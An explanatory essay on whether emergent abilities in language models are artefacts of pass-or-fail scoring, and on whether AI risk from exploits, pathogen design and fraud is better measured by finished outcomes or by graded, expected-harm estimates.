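# Why all-or-nothing outcomes may be the right measure of AI risk

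## Background: how pass-or-fail scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

In a capability evaluation, testers measure what an AI system can do by giving it tasks, such as sums, exam questions, programs to write or a simulated network to break into, and scoring the results. Developers and governments rely on these tests partly to find out whether a system could do serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge among the potentially dangerous abilities to assess, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy.

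A score that counts only finished, correct work can stay near zero through years of steady improvement and then rise sharply, while a score that counts partial progress may rise the whole time for the same systems doing the same tasks. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the sudden jumps are real. The debate matters beyond statistics because people can prepare for a danger they can see growing.

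### What the scores count

The dispute centres on language models, which write text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in a sum, often a digit. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. Its error is usually measured by the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100% and about 1 if it was 37%.

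Loss measures how well the model predicts, though, and most people want to know whether it can do the sum. Suppose the model answers 1234 + 5678 with 6913 instead of 6912. A pass-or-fail score is 1 if the whole task is right and 0 otherwise, so this answer gets 0, the same as a blank one. A partial-credit score rises with how much of the task is right, so this answer gets credit for having three of the four digits right.

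This section mainly uses two pass-or-fail scores, each of which is either 1 or 0. Exact string match gives 1 if the model's answer is identical to the target. Multiple choice grade gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. Token edit distance is a smoother alternative to exact string match, and counts the tokens you would have to add, delete or replace to turn the answer into the target. For multiple choice, the smoother alternative is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that goes from 10% to 20% on the correct option usually improves its Brier score even if it still picks a wrong one.

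*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a general definition of the relation between the two kinds of score. Let Z be the hidden quality of a model's answers at a given scale, and let τ be the bar for a pass. The benchmark score is just the probability that Z is above τ. If Z rises gradually and most of its values lie close together, nearly all of them clear the bar within a narrow range of scales, so the score jumps even though the underlying quality does not.

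### Emergent abilities, and why they worried people

By 2022 researchers knew that a model's loss follows scaling laws, falling smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, training data and computing power. Particular skills did not always improve so smoothly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI published in 2020. On three-digit addition, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters was right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. The paper suggests that smooth loss and abrupt skills can coexist for the same reason that daily weather is harder to predict than seasonal averages.

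Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave this pattern a lasting definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of performance against scale, performance stays at the level of random guessing until a critical size, then climbs well above that level.

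"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of cases. GPT-3 could add four- and five-digit numbers only at 175 billion parameters. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. The most instructive case may be Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at every size, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which kept much the same design, beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters. These models are long out of date, but the case still matters here because a well-informed guess about what scale would not deliver turned out to be wrong.

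That kind of error becomes a safety problem when it involves something more dangerous than word meanings. Suppose a developer tests a small model for some harmful skill, finds nothing, and trains a model ten times larger. The clean result is some evidence about the larger model if skills improve gradually, but very little if they can appear suddenly between one size and the next. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that, although their own examples were harmless, harmful abilities could appear at scale in the same way and would be hard to anticipate. Wei and colleagues listed risks that might exist only in future models, including inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content. Testing the large model itself doesn't fully solve the problem, since, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a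 lower bound on the worst that a model can do.

By spring 2023, the worry had reached the public. In an open letter, more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warned of unpredictable models "with emergent capabilities".

### The argument that the scoring makes the jump

That same spring, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) at Stanford proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models had been improving smoothly all along. They argued that the sudden jump came from the researchers' choice of score. Their derivation has four short steps.

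Start with the loss. Let N be the number of parameters, and suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.

(They use this form only for illustration. Any smooth fall would serve.) Since loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, undoing the logarithm gives the chance that the model gets a single token right:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)).

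Now require a whole answer of L tokens, all correct. If an error on one token is independent of errors on the others, the chances multiply:

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L × loss(N)).

Edit distance behaves quite differently. The expected number of wrong tokens is roughly the length of the answer times the error rate, so it moves in proportion to the error rate and does not compound:

edit distance(N) ≈ L × (1 − p(N)).

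A made-up family of models shows how much difference this makes. Let every tenfold increase in parameters halve the loss.

| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | below 0.001% | 3.2 |
| 10× | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 0.005% | 2.0 |
| 100× | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 0.7% | 1.1 |
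| 1,000× | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 8% | 0.6 |
| 10,000× | 0.0625 | 94% | 73% | 29% | 0.3 |

The last column shows errors falling at every step, with no special size anywhere. The column for twenty tokens, read alone, would suggest that the two smallest models cannot do the task at all and that the ability appears somewhere past a hundredfold increase in size. In the formula, L multiplies the loss, so a longer answer shifts the same curve towards larger models without changing its shape on a logarithmic scale of size. In this family, matching the five-token score on a twenty-token answer takes a hundred times as many parameters, and the score is too low to notice throughout that extra range.

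A small model's success rate can also be too low for the test to detect. A fifty-question test cannot record a score between zero and 2%, so the smallest model in the table, with its 0.7% chance of getting five tokens right, will usually score exactly zero. Besides the choice of score, Schaeffer and colleagues name two other causes of the apparent jump. The tests have too few questions to measure the small models, and the graphs include too few large models, so readers see a sudden rise between two distant points.

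Wei's group had partly anticipated this in 2022, when they warned that exact match on long answers might make compounding small gains look like emergence. They also found that loss on six emergent tasks was already improving at model sizes where the headline scores had not moved. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answer over which small gains could compound. The Stanford group replied that multiple choice grade also has a sharp threshold. With four options, a model whose probability on the right answer rises from 24% to 26% may flip from wrong to right on that question, and a similar rise across many such questions at once looks like a sudden new ability.

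They then tested the idea, beginning with GPT-3's arithmetic. They collected outputs on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition from the four model sizes that the public could then query (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). The models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits when scored by exact match, but the same outputs improved smoothly with size when scored by edit distance. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, as p^L predicts. This second result is the stronger evidence, because it shows that abilities thought to be absent were present at a low level. The edit-distance result is weak evidence of smoothness because it rests on only four models, with a gap of a factor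 of 26 between the largest two, and the researchers had themselves complained about having too few large models.

The researchers next examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many claimed emergent abilities. If a jump came from the model and the task rather than the scoring, it should appear under any reasonable metric. In a hand-compiled list of claimed cases, jumps appeared under only 4 of the 39 preferred metrics, and two of those, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. That percentage is harder to interpret without a count of how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. For LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were available, the jumps under multiple choice grade disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score. The researchers also raised the problem of multiple comparisons,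 since some jumps could appear by chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give close to 90,000 combinations (the researchers' own estimate of about a million looks like a slip).

Their last test deliberately produced jumps in vision models, for which nobody had claimed emergent abilities. They took small image networks whose performance improved unremarkably with size and changed the score. One network compressed and rebuilt photographs. Its average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. Others recognised handwritten characters, and requiring several characters in a row to be correct produced a jump much like the published ones. The test shows that a score can make an ability appear emergent, but it cannot show that this happened in any given language model.

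In its strongest form, the argument is that the scoring produces the jump, because the jump disappears when the same model outputs are scored differently. The arithmetic that explains the jump also predicts where it will occur, so a tester with a finer score or a bigger test could have tracked the ability from the start. Schaeffer applied this argument to artificial general intelligence in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023): "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

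The paper is more careful than that remark. It says it does not claim that language models cannot display emergent abilities; it disputes the cases published up to then. It says the independence assumption "is not true" and defends it as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves. An appendix calls the assumption of a constant error rate across tokens "empirically false". Real errors cluster; a model that forgets to carry a digit, for example, tends to get the next digit wrong as well.

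### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Later work has challenged the first step of the derivation most strongly. The argument needs the loss on the particular task to fall smoothly, but the loss known to fall smoothly is the overall loss, an average over every kind of text in the training data. An average can fall smoothly even when its components change abruptly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) tracks the loss on individual examples during training to find breakthroughs that the aggregate curve conceals.

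Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, question the scores themselves. They point out that a model which gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 is one token away from the right answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. Edit distance improves smoothly, but it may not measure arithmetic ability. They also object that the Stanford graphs of accuracy with extra test data use a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look small. This objection is only partly right, because the Stanford claim was that the rise is predictable, and a predictable rise can still be large. But whichever axis is used, a model that gets nearly every sum right is very different in practice from one that gets a tenth of them right.

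In the most direct test, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted the models' performance on twelve benchmarks against training loss instead of size. On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 and only then began to rise. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Models of different sizes began to improve on them at the same loss.

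They then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the turning point stayed where it was. The Brier score, which the Stanford team had relied on, did improve a little before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain that it can improve without a model learning anything about the questions. A model that always answers A with total confidence scores 1.5, while one that always gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, and only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge. They suspect the same thing happened in the LaMDA result, where they calculate that only the largest model beat guessing, though they had to infer how the Stanford team had normalised the scores.

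Performance stays flat up to the threshold and then climbs gradually. This is better evidence that improvement is hard to predict than that it is sudden. Someone who had seen only the flat stretch would have had no warning from the benchmark that performance was about to rise, even though the rise was gradual. The figure of 2.2 is specific to the paper's data and tokenization, and does not carry over to other models.

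An average score can also stay flat for other reasons. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, when researchers sort the questions in such tasks by difficulty, performance on the hard ones first worsens with scale and then recovers, while performance on the easy ones rises, dips and rises again. These opposite movements can cancel out in the average. Sorting the questions makes progress visible before the jump, as the Stanford team would expect, but that progress does not follow their smooth curve.

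*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) gives a different answer, based on training the same model many times. Scaling graphs usually show one training run per size. This study trained 200 small models at each size on an addition task, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had more or less learned to add longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size. But a graph with one run per size could still show a jump, because the run at one size happened to fall in the failing cluster and the run at the next size in the successful one.

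The runs still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues scored them by the worst loss on any token in the answer, a continuous measure with no built-in threshold. They found the same on MMLU after resetting the final layers of a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 80 times and retraining it each time on a mixture in which a tenth of the data was exam questions. In a statistical test, the probability of so clear a split arising from a single cluster was below one in a thousand. The failing models in the MMLU experiment mostly had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format, which is a simpler skill than knowing the exam subjects. Resetting the last layers of a small model is also only a stand-in for training a large one from scratch many times, which would be too expensive.

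On this account, each side of the 2022–23 dispute was partly right. The jump in a given model is real, because the model has either learned the trick or not, but the chance of learning it changes smoothly with scale. This may also explain why surveys of large populations of models can find no jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of two collections, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition, only slow and sometimes wavy curves. Averaging over thousands of separate runs would produce such curves even if every run had jumped.

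Recent work has begun to show what changes inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed small models of 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten seeds at each size. On the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed, and it came earlier, on average, in larger models. The jump coincided with components called attention heads learning where to look in the earlier text. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. These jumps occur during training and on single prompts, so they do not by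 themselves show that a skill will appear suddenly from one generation of models to the next.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, and presents it as a direct counterexample to the mirage claim. The problem is artificial, but it shows that genuine thresholds can exist. It is much less clear how many of the published emergent abilities had one.

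Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the inner workings of models in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They judge that the choice of metric explains some reported cases and not others, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives practical advice that suits this uncertainty. Before claiming emergence, a researcher should try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for internal signs that change before the visible jump.

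### Three views of the same curve

There are three views of what it means for risk when a score stays at zero and then climbs. The first is that the scoring creates the jump while the underlying skill grows steadily, so partial-credit scores are the better measure and should show a dangerous ability as it develops. The second, which Jason Wei took in his reply to the Stanford paper, is that the finished outcome is what counts. On this view, an exploit that almost works gives an attacker no access, so a pass-or-fail score is right whatever it does to the shape of the curve. The third is that risk is a matter of degree even if each attempt either succeeds or fails, because the expected harm to society depends on how likely success is and how many people are trying.

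## The case for scoring the finished outcome

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, the best-known reply to the Stanford paper, Jason Wei grants that some skills that jump under exact match improve smoothly under a softer score. He argues that the jump still matters because exact match is what people want for many tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants only 38. Wei writes that 37 is perhaps closer than −2.591, but that giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and that any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary.

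Partial credit does depend on an arbitrary choice of rule. A rule that counts correct digits gives half marks to an answer of 37, while a rule based on distance gives it nearly full marks. The two rules can also rank answers in opposite orders. If the right answer is 200, 199 scores higher than 900 on distance but lower on correct digits.

Whether a near miss is useful depends on what the number is for. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) explains the Stanford view with a sum much like Wei's, 100 + 278, for which 376 seems far more accurate than −9.34. An answer of 376 would be close enough for a shopper estimating a bill, but a caller who dials extension 376 instead of 378 reaches the wrong person.

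The computer scientist Boaz Barak illustrates the reply in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. How sharply it rises depends on how consistent the jumps are. As a made-up example, suppose the jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. Raising the average from 90 to 110 centimetres then raises the success rate from about 2% to 98%. If the standard deviation is 20 centimetres, the same improvement raises the success rate only from 31% to 69%.

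Barak accepts that steady progress can be hidden. In earlier work, he and his colleagues trained networks on a puzzle about odd and even counts, and found that the error fell abruptly while the relevant weights grew more gradually. But he doesn't conclude that every emergent ability is a mirage, because many real tasks require getting many things right at once. One wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can make everything after it wrong. People also may not know how to break a hard task into simpler parts until they have solved it. So even if they could predict a model's loss perfectly, they might not be able to list the tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computing power cannot.

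In a forum thread about the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter applies this point to AI risk, writing that some important capabilities are "inherently all-or-nothing" and that nobody has yet found smooth measures that track them. Another says a straight line on a graph of prediction error is of little use to someone who doesn't know where on the line a model could develop a new pathogen.

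### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but their remarks combine into something like this:

1. Harm comes from completed outcomes, and near misses do no harm.
2. A measure of risk should follow harm.
3. So the valid measure of risk is a pass-or-fail score.
4. For many dangerous tasks, that score stays near zero and then rises sharply as models improve.
5. So the jump is a real jump in impact, whatever happens to the underlying skill.

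The fourth step follows from the Stanford team's own arithmetic, at least for tasks with many necessary parts. The others need more checking.

### How all-or-nothing harmful outcomes are

An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to do something the owner hasn't allowed. It looks like the clearest all-or-nothing case, since the attacker's code either runs on the target or doesn't. The benchmark *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can turn known flaws into attacks. An agent can succeed only if it captures a "flag", which proves that it ran code without authorisation.

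A failed exploit can still have an effect, often a crash. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes 45 tasks built on 40 known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels, the core of each operating system. The agents could trigger a flaw and crash the system, but they had trouble turning the crash into the particular kind of control the task required. A crash gives an attacker no access, but it takes the machine out of service, which is itself a harm if the machine runs a hospital's records. When the flaw is new, the crash report also helps both the next attacker and the engineer who has to repair the flaw find it.

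An unfinished attack can still produce something more useful than a crash. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides exploitation into 16 separately checked abilities, from reaching the faulty code to full control, and some of the intermediate abilities are general-purpose building blocks. The kernel benchmark counts a building block as a pass, although it is only one part of a complete attack. The same piece of work can therefore be a finished outcome under one benchmark and earn partial credit under another. Even a complete exploit only provides access, and a thief must still find something worth stealing.

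In the forum thread on Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, one commenter writes that people might be fine with an AI system that can design up to 90% of a pathogen, but "very dead at 100%". This all-or-nothing view of synthesis is most intuitive for things that reproduce. A virus either can multiply in its host or cannot, so a design that lacks one essential part may be harmless. The view is less intuitive for a poison, because the harm falls gradually as the batch gets smaller or less pure.

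The 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing who is using the system. If a trained biologist could supply the missing tenth, the system is already dangerous when that biologist uses it. A failed attempt leaves materials, notes, practice and perhaps some idea of which step went wrong, which can shorten the next attempt. But it may also injure the person responsible or draw the attention of the police.

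Agent tasks vary more than either of these. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist's job in five steps: define the business question, fetch the data, build the analysis, draft the report and present the findings. In the paper's economic model, a job produces nothing until every step is done, so it is all-or-nothing by definition. In practice, an agent that does the first three steps well and then writes a poor report still leaves a working analysis that someone else can use. Similarly, a programmer can often finish a half-written program.

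An agent that fetches the wrong data produces a report that is worse than none, because a reader may believe it. If the agent does the other four steps competently, a score for steps completed would rank it above the agent with the sound analysis and the poor report. In this case, Wei has good reason to distrust partial credit.

The first premise, that harm occurs only when a task is completed, fits misuse, where somebody wants the harmful thing finished, much better than it fits accidents. In an accident, the harm is the agent's failure at its task, as when a company asks an agent to delete old customer records and it deletes the current ones. For misuse, the premise is a good approximation when the unfinished work is worth little, as with a virus that cannot multiply, but a poor one when somebody can continue that work.

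### What a measure of risk is for

People want measures of risk so they can judge how much harm a model could do now and get a warning about the next model. A finished outcome is the natural thing to count when judging present harm. For a warning, any measure that changes early enough will do, even if it doesn't measure harm itself. Doctors treat high blood pressure, which most patients can't feel, because it predicts strokes.

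Wei accepts this. He writes that a smoothly improving surrogate measure would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score they care about, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. He prefers exact match mainly because researchers work to raise the scores they report, so benchmarks steer research. That is a good reason when the skill is arithmetic, but a much weaker one for safety tests, because nobody should be trying to raise a model's score at making weapons.

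Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that in many cases "we ultimately care about the nonlinear metric". It also warns that smooth scores may be a product of hindsight, because researchers identify them only after seeing a jump on the pass-or-fail score. Users discover what a new model can do by trying to get useful work out of it, and usefulness tends to follow the pass-or-fail score.

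The same complaint came up in the forum thread on Schaeffer and colleagues. A critic pointed out that nobody had designed the original tasks to produce jumps, whereas the Stanford team had chosen edit distance afterwards to explain the jumps away. A defender answered that partial credit is a natural idea. Teachers rarely score students the way the Brier score does because they can't see the probabilities in a student's head, and because detailed marking takes a lot of work. The defender also predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would keep showing smooth progress on most benchmarks. This is the right kind of test because it fixes the measure in advance. Du and colleagues later found that the Brier score on exam questions began to improve at the same point as accuracy, which counts against the prediction for those benchmarks.

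Even for judging present harm, a pass-or-fail score is valid only if the pass mark is set at the point where harm begins. In *ExploitGym*, an attacker that captures the flag still fails if a second AI agent, reading the record of the attempt, finds that it got in through an easier flaw than the intended one or reused a public exploit. This rule makes sense for testing whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw, but an attack through the easier flaw would be no less harmful to the owner of a real computer. Exact string match can also be too strict, since it fails a program that differs from the reference answer only in the name of a variable, even though the program runs just as well. The argument therefore supports scoring finished outcomes, but not every pass-or-fail score a benchmark might use.

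### Jumps in ability, jumps in impact, and surprises

People arguing about emergence often conflate three claims: that the underlying ability jumps, that its impact jumps, and that nobody can predict the jump. Each can be true without the others. An aircraft gains speed smoothly along a runway and takes off at a speed the pilot calculated beforehand. The change from rolling to flying is a predictable jump in impact, with no jump in speed. A share price can move in small steps and still reach a level no one predicted.

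In Wei's sum, Barak's hurdle and the remark about the pathogen, ability can grow smoothly while impact jumps. None of them establishes that the jump is unpredictable. The hurdle even suggests that it is predictable, since a coach who measured the athlete's jumps every week could estimate quite well when the athlete would start clearing it.

A commenter in the thread on Schaeffer and colleagues' paper compares two imaginary forecasts. In the first, language models suddenly become competent hackers when developers use 10^28 arithmetic operations to train them. In the second, the change is just as sudden, but nobody can predict how much training it will take. The commenter writes that both are worrying, but the second is far more so. A government that believed the first forecast could estimate when models would reach that amount of training and repair its most important systems before then.

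Wei thinks many jumps are unpredictable, but he has separate evidence for this. He writes that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, but could not predict other behaviours even from models trained with half of it. He also argues that the ability itself sometimes jumps. On a task that uses the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss has a large kink, and on some BIG-Bench tasks several partial-credit scores rise sharply at the same model size as the strict score. None of this evidence depends on whether exact match is the right score.

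Barak comes closer to deriving surprise from all-or-nothing outcomes. If a task needs many parts and nobody can list them in advance, nobody knows which partial skills to watch. But the surprise then comes from not knowing the parts. When people understand the stages well, as they do for much of software exploitation, an all-or-nothing outcome can be much easier to anticipate.

Steady improvement can also produce a jump in impact because of how people decide when to rely on a machine. In an economic model by Demirer and colleagues, a firm can give an AI system several consecutive steps and have a worker check only the last output. Suppose a job has three steps, each of which takes a worker 10 minutes by hand. Checking the AI system's output takes 12 minutes, however many steps it covers, and if the output is wrong, the system starts again and the worker checks again. Using AI for a single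 step never saves time, because checking the output takes longer than doing the step by hand. If the system gets each step right 70% of the time, it gets all three right 34% of the time, and the job takes 35 minutes on average, compared with 30 by hand. At 75% per step, the average falls to 28 minutes. The worker therefore switches from doing all three steps by hand to leaving them all to the AI system when its success rate per step reaches about 74%.

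The number of steps that no person looks at jumps at the switching point, while the time saved starts at zero and grows from there. For safety, the number of unchecked steps may be the more important quantity. Demirer and colleagues find that the steps people give to AI tend to be adjacent, as the model predicts. Their tests do not follow firms over time as AI improves, so the sudden switch remains a prediction. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar result from a model in which the qualities of a job's tasks multiply together. Firms in that model automate in discrete stages, sometimes several tasks at once, even when the machines improve smoothly.

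Some programmers have reported that a small gain in AI models' ability led to a large change in how they used them. Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had felt like an inflection point in November 2025. By his account, the models were only incrementally better, but they had crossed "an invisible capability line" that opened up many harder coding problems. In *November Inflection* (2026), a programmer of almost four decades recalls writing a last line of code by hand in late 2025, without knowing at the time that it was the last. These are personal impressions, and they are not independent, because the essay quotes Willison.

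Even a steep curve does little damage to planning if each new model moves only a short way along it, because the jumps people experience are then smaller. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats sudden improvements as manageable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. It found only a few cases in the literature on emergence in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. These included GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on the Hindsight Neglect task, each with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training computation. Most reported jumps were 50 percentage points or less.

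It also argues that a jump in one narrow skill should do limited harm, because other skills will then hold the system back. That is right if the other skills are weak, but a narrow jump can have a broad effect when it supplies the last missing skill. Suppose a task needs six skills, and a system has five of them at 99% and the sixth at 5%. The system completes the task about 5% of the time. If the sixth skill alone jumps to 95%, the system completes the task about 90% of the time.

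### Where the two sides still disagree

Separating the three claims resolves much of the disagreement. Schaeffer and colleagues ask whether a model family's behaviour really changes suddenly. They call the task and the metric "distinct and meaningful choices", and nothing in their paper implies that a half-working exploit is half as bad as a working one. Wei and Barak discuss which score matters to the person who uses the answer. Someone can consistently believe that a model's error rate per token falls steadily, that its rate of finished exploits rises sharply as a result, and that victims care only about the finished exploits.

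Some of the paper's admirers go further than it does. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, Andrew Ng compares pass-or-fail scoring to a combination lock with ten digits. Ng concludes from the steady gains on each digit that harmful uses of AI will also grow gradually and that testers will have plenty of time to spot them. But the lock doesn't show that harmful uses will grow gradually, because it opens only when all ten digits are right. A model with 80% accuracy per digit opens it 11% of the time, and a model with 95% accuracy opens it 60% of the time. Gradual improvement gives testers time only if they measure progress on the individual digits, which requires knowing what the digits are.

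The remaining dispute is mostly about prediction. Sanmi Koyejo, the Stanford paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that the transitions are much more predictable than people think. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain even in continuous measures and single-step tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the disagreement as unresolved and adds that researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make such jumps easier to forecast.

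In the report's own example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A forecast based only on model size would have missed this jump, even if it used a smooth score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a more troubling case, in which someone outside the developer finds such a technique for a model already in wide use, and many users suddenly gain abilities that no safety test has covered.

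## The case that risk is graded even when each outcome is all-or-nothing

People who model risk usually want to know how much harm to expect in a year from all attacks together. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, work this out by multiplying three numbers for each kind of attack and adding up the results:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

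Each attempt still either works or fails, but its chance of success can take any value from 0 to 1, so the total harm can grow gradually with the attackers' skill instead of suddenly appearing at some threshold. Suppose criminals try a fraud 10,000 times a year and take $5,000 each time they succeed. The expected annual loss is $500,000 if 1% of attempts succeed and $1 million if 2% do.

AI's contribution to risk is the total with AI minus the total without it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines uplift this way for attempts to make a dangerous pathogen. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do the same for nine kinds of cyberattack. They first estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage without AI. They then estimate how each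 number would change if attackers had a model that could solve progressively harder test problems. Nine security experts gave estimates for one kind of ransomware attack, and language models simulating experts gave estimates for all nine kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues object to the usual practice of AI developers, who add safeguards once a model passes a set level on a capability test. They argue that nobody can tell how much these safeguards reduce the risk, because nobody has measured the risk itself.

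Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies this approach to people acting alone who try to start an epidemic. In the model, each person either can or cannot make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory. Of roughly 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, about 1% can do so now. Righetti estimates the effect of AI coaching that raises that share to 11%, makes other groups more capable too, and helps with planning the attack. After allowing for how few people would want to try and how many would fail for other reasons, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are informed guesses, and the plausible range for the higher probability runs from 0.15% to 13%. But each extra percentage point adds about 200,000 graduates who could make the virus,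 so a rise to 6% would bring half the increase in that group.

Other forecasters also treat the risk as a matter of degree. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of an outbreak would be twice as high. They presumably expect the steps outside the laboratory to stop many attackers.

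### Cheap retries

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and k attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, 100 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who gets only one attempt needs a 50% success rate for an even chance, but an attacker who gets 100 attempts needs only 0.7%. A tester who ran the model once on each task would probably have dismissed a model with that rate. An attacker who can easily retry therefore reaches an even chance of success with an earlier, less capable model.

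Risk is still graded when an attacker can try many times. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 10% to 95% as the chance per attempt goes from 0.1% to 3%. Unlike that chance, the expected number of successes rises in proportion to p, since it equals k × p for k attempts that each succeed with probability p. The expected number matters for fraud because a fraudster earns money from every success, whereas a spy who needs to enter one network once cares only about the first.

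Retries also add up across all the users of a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a single answer either contains dangerous instructions or doesn't, but the probability that a given request produces them is continuous. Many requests that looked harmless in a single trial had a probability below 1% but above zero. A test with a few hundred requests can easily miss dangerous answers that will occur in a service that handles billions. The researchers used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

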